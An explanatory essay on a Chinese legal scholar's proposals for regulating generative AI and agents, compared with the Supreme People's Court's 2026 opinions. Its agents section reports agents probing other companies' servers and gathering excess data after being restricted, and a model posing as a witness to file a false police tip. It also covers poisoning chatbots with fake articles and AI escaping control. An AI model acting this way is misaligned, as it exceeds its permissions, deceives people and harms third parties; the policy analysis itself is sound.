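Chen thinks the law should require generative AI to be secure, reliable and controllable. To achieve this, he proposes checks before release, limited disclosure, supervised trials and a liability scheme. Most of these proposals appear in his preprint, *Promotion on the Legal Framework and Its Practice for the Normative Development*. In 2026 he added proposals for AI in the courts and for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves.

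### Security, reliability, controllability

The three words are also an official slogan. Chen and Chen (2024) quoted them from a Politburo study session. Xi Jinping used them again in April 2025, and the Supreme People's Court (2026) cited those remarks when it issued its opinions on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. In the preprint, Chen tries to give each word a legal meaning.

Chen wants security requirements to cover both the system and the people responsible for it. Data collection, training and labelling must be free from threats, providers must encrypt their databases and teach security, and the government must define each party's rights and duties. But he wants the law to excuse providers, or reduce their liability, in cases of force majeure or malicious attack.

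Reliability means that a system makes accurate, fair and safe decisions within the limits of law and ethics. Chen expects AI will always have flaws, so he asks regulators to allow for them and to raise the standard as the technology improves.

Controllability means that people decide whether and how AI generates something. Much of Chen's discussion concerns "residual risk", the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions. Using ChatGPT as his example, he wants the model assessed for weaknesses, biases and potential for abuse, then continuously monitored and repaired. Providers would also filter the output and sort users by identity and purpose, giving trained professionals more access than the general public. Chen does not set a standard for passing any of these steps, nor does he say how much residual risk is too much or who could keep a model off the market because of it.

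### Reviews, disclosure and sandboxes

Chen supports the ex-ante review in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which applies to services that could sway or mobilise the public. He thinks it makes people more willing to trust AI and encourages companies to examine their own products. Because a broad review would raise costs, he wants clearer limits on its scope and methods, but he does not name any services to add or remove.

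Chen approves of letting inspectors ask about training data and algorithms, because the authorities can then protect personal information during training instead of after a leak. To protect trade secrets, he wants precise limits on what inspectors may demand. He would also use disclosure to help copyright owners, who could refuse to let developers crawl their work or ask for its removal. But owners can only object if they know a developer has used their work, and Chen doesn't say how much of a training set a company may hide from them.

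The regulatory sandbox comes from finance. Companies test products under relaxed rules while officials try out possible regulations and learn how the technology works. If a rule works, officials would extend it to everyone else. Chen hopes this approach will avoid "one tube and die", the preprint's garbled translation of 一管就死, a Chinese saying that an industry dies as soon as the state regulates it.

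Under agile governance, officials try a rule on a few companies, keep it if it works, retest models after a correction and tighten duties when compliance becomes cheaper. Chen would also have regulators match their effort to each provider's size and business. More ambitiously, he wants to turn legal rules into code that computers can enforce, which he believes would remove the subjectivity of human interpretation. That could work for a labelling duty, but probably not for deciding whether a story infringes copyright.

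Chen only outlines his sandbox and sets no rules on who may enter, which duties officials may relax or who compensates a user harmed during a test. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, fill in much of this. They would base the sandbox on a decision of the national legislature or on a unified AI law. Applicants would have to show real innovation, a sufficiently mature project and a benefit to the public, and small companies would get some preference. Exemptions from the normal rules would depend on the length of the test, the use and the type of user. At the end, regulators would choose among five possible findings, and the company would have to properly handle the data it had collected and help write a report.

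Another proposal, *How to Resolve the Collingridge Dilemma in Generative Artificial Intelligence Regulation?* (2025), addresses the problem that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. The paper combines room for experiments and errors with clear duties, public participation, oversight and accountability. Chen wants most of these too, but does not join them into one procedure.

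### Who is liable for a bad output?

Chen opposes strict liability, under which a provider would pay even if it had taken proper care, because he thinks it would discourage innovation. The standard for proper care depends on the content.

A provider is directly responsible for content that crosses basic legal and political lines. Chen's examples are racial discrimination, the promotion of cults and breaches of the "four basic principles", presumably the Communist Party's Four Cardinal Principles, which include upholding the Party's leadership. For ordinary infringement he prefers a safe harbour, a rule that frees a provider from liability if it promptly removes unlawful content once notified. For "high-risk" content, a term he does not define, the provider must also promise that the same or similar content will not appear again.

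In a hypothetical case, a user asks a company's chatbot for a short story, and it returns a page copied from a living novelist's book. The novelist complains. Under Chen's scheme, the company must delete the page and tell the user to delete it too, and it is not liable if it does so promptly. If the user replies that the page doesn't infringe, the company may restore it. If a court later sides with the novelist, the company is liable for restoring the page and must promise that the chatbot won't produce the same page again, though the promise doesn't cover a close imitation.

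The next day the chatbot writes a recruitment leaflet for a banned cult. The company is responsible even if nobody complains, and deleting the leaflet is no defence. If the leaflet counts as high-risk, which seems likely, the company must also prevent the chatbot from writing similar leaflets in different words.

Chen's proposal is weakest on the copied page. On the most natural reading of the preprint, a company that deletes the page at once doesn't have to promise anything about the future, so the chatbot could give the same page to the next user and the novelist would have to complain again. Chen defends this light duty by arguing that chatbot output is usually private and that "similar" is too vague a standard for ordinary infringement. He expects to extend the duty to similar content once checking for it becomes affordable. Xu Wei (2024) goes further in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, arguing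 that a provider that has received a notice must keep the harmful content from appearing again, but only for a certain period and within limits that depend on its business model and the state of the technology.

Chen is also unclear about users who trick a chatbot. He treats a user who deliberately induces illegal content as its producer, and he would excuse providers when their systems are maliciously attacked. Yet he also writes that a provider has no excuse when content crosses the bottom line. If a user had tricked the chatbot into writing the cult leaflet, Chen's rules would both excuse the provider and hold it responsible.

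### The Supreme People's Court's rules

The court's opinions of 7 September 2026 contain 24 articles guiding judges on much the same problems. Under Article 2, judges should balance individual rights against the growth of the industry with an "inclusive and prudent" attitude. Article 3 makes fault the basis of liability unless a statute provides otherwise. People's Daily (2026) explained that too heavy a burden at this early stage could discourage innovation.

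Chinese courts were already applying a fault standard. Liang describes a case in which a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the company behind the chatbot, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026.

Article 7 contains a safe harbour for output that harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The victim must send the provider preliminary evidence and proof of identity. If the provider then fails to act promptly, for example by no longer generating the content, it is liable for the damage. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, told CCTV News (2026) that providers cannot predict every prompt or check every output in advance, but can and should act after a notice. Chen uses similar reasoning, but both he and the court borrow from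 a rule that China has long applied to internet platforms, so the similarity is not evidence that the court followed him.

The court is stricter than Chen in some ways. Stopping generation goes further than deleting one answer. Judges may also hold a provider liable without notice if the infringement was obvious, as Jiang (2026) explains in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, an account of the drafting published in the court's newspaper.

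The copied page would also be treated differently, because Article 7 does not cover copyright. According to China Youth Daily (2026), judges in copyright cases must match liability to each party's control over the output and its duty of care, considering who supplied the training data, what precautions the company took and how much it earned. The novelist would first show that the chatbot produced the page and that it closely resembles the book. A developer that denied infringement would then have to produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. That may conflict with the secrecy Chen wants for companies. The court did not decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission, because opinions differed too widely.

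### Agents, data and judges

In November 2026 Chen turned from what AI writes to the actions it takes. In their Yicai column *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展*, Chen and Wang Bingjiao (2026) call the model a new "point of loss of control" (失控点) for data. They argue that an agent that can use tools may reach or move real data, so its mistakes are no longer limited to wrong answers.

According to the column, someone asked a group of agents on Tencent Cloud to look up directions in parks. When the mapping service Amap restricted their access, the agents collected more geographic data than they needed and probed other companies' servers. The column also describes Anthropic's model Claude posing as a witness during an automated web test and submitting a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website.

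Chen and Wang propose three controls for agents that can call outside services. An access whitelist would limit an agent to approved sites and tools, so an agent without permission to use the police website could not have submitted the tip. Audit logs would let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, and an automatic cut-off would stop an agent that behaved abnormally, for example by probing a stranger's server. The controls are sensible, but a whitelist that includes the open web would stop very little, and somebody has to define "abnormal" in advance. Chen and Wang write only that such controls "may" (可) be installed, so they might not mean to make them a legal duty.

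Chen and Wang worry about training data as much as they do about agents. They describe a case from state television's consumer-rights broadcast in which a marketing company invented a smart bracelet and put more than ten fake articles about it online. Within two hours, several leading chatbots were recommending the bracelet. Chen and Wang want national standards for data quality, clear limits on web crawling and records of where each dataset came from. Developers would screen both their training data and the sources their chatbots consult. Data suppliers and labelling contractors would have their own duties because they also handle the data.

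This is a lot of compliance work for an industry that Chen wanted to treat gently in 2025. He and Wang still warn against excessive caution, using the common idiom "giving up food for fear of choking" (因噎废食).

Chen and Xu set a firmer limit in their September column on the courts. If an AI output materially affects someone's rights, a person must review it, and the parties must be able to challenge it. They grade judicial AI by its use and effect, rather than by the usual division in which software does clerical work and judges do the thinking. They point out that sorting cases or summarising evidence already affects what a judge sees first, while a model can offer useful analysis of a difficult legal question.

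Chen and Xu say a judge must understand the basis for a machine's conclusion, check the key facts and be able to reject the conclusion. Just signing it is not enough. They worry about "automation bias", the habit of trusting a suggestion because it looks technical and authoritative. Their safety line here doesn't depend on how young the industry is or on China's competition with other countries.

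### What would trigger tighter rules?

China still has no general AI law. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan, which Fu, Chang and Su (2026) quote in *智能之治*, calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. According to Chen and Chen, the 2023 plan already listed a draft AI law. China National Radio (2026), reporting from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, described the legislation as still under way.

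The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Fu, Chang and Su also quote, calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also calls for officials to explore sandboxes and "trigger-based supervision" (触发式监管), which generally means leaving a business alone until it crosses a set threshold. Sandboxes were in use before Chen's preprint. Luo and Hong cite results that a Beijing centre for AI training data published in April 2024.

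Chen specifies what triggers action in individual cases. A notice starts the duty to delete, a court ruling can start the duty not to repeat, and abnormal behaviour triggers an agent's shutdown. He also says when one rule should tighten, since the duty to block similar content begins when checking becomes cheap enough. But he gives no trigger based on danger. The preprint calls for "indicators" to control how strict supervision should be, yet he names none, and he doesn't say what would count as the "sufficient evidence" he wants before lawmakers act. It could be a number of accidents, a failed safety test or a new capability, and each would lead to a different law.

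Li Shuguang, the law dean at Tianjin University, comes closer to an answer. In September 2026 he proposed identifying risks by what a system can do as well as by where people use it, as China Science Daily (2026) reported. He also wants a basic AI law soon, and rules on agents' identity, authorisation and records. Li gives no thresholds either, but his approach would let regulators act on a dangerous capability before it caused an accident.

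### Loss of control

Chen mentions catastrophic risk only briefly. In the preprint, he says that more general AI is harder to control and cites an article by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten on the existential risks of language models, but he takes from it only the difficulty of balancing control against capability. He names public fear as the consequence, not human extinction or a permanent loss of power. Chen and Chen go slightly further. They warn that true artificial general intelligence could affect national security and people's lives more severely, and that people may struggle to control it or even to take part in what it produces.

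Other Chinese commentators address the danger directly. In a September 2026 speech reported by Yicai (2026), Liu Yuanchun, an economist and president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, asked whether AI could escape human control altogether and replace humanity. He argued that if the industry leaders who warn of devastating effects are right, society needs comprehensive regulation and a safety net, set up well in advance. He rejected the idea that society will adjust safely by itself.

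Some of Chen's tools would help against such a danger. Whitelists and cut-offs restrict what an agent can do, and his controllability requirement leaves the final decision to people. But he designed the cut-offs to protect data, and a system able to evade its operators might evade the cut-offs too. He doesn't propose tests for dangerous capabilities or conditions under which a developer would have to stop training a model.
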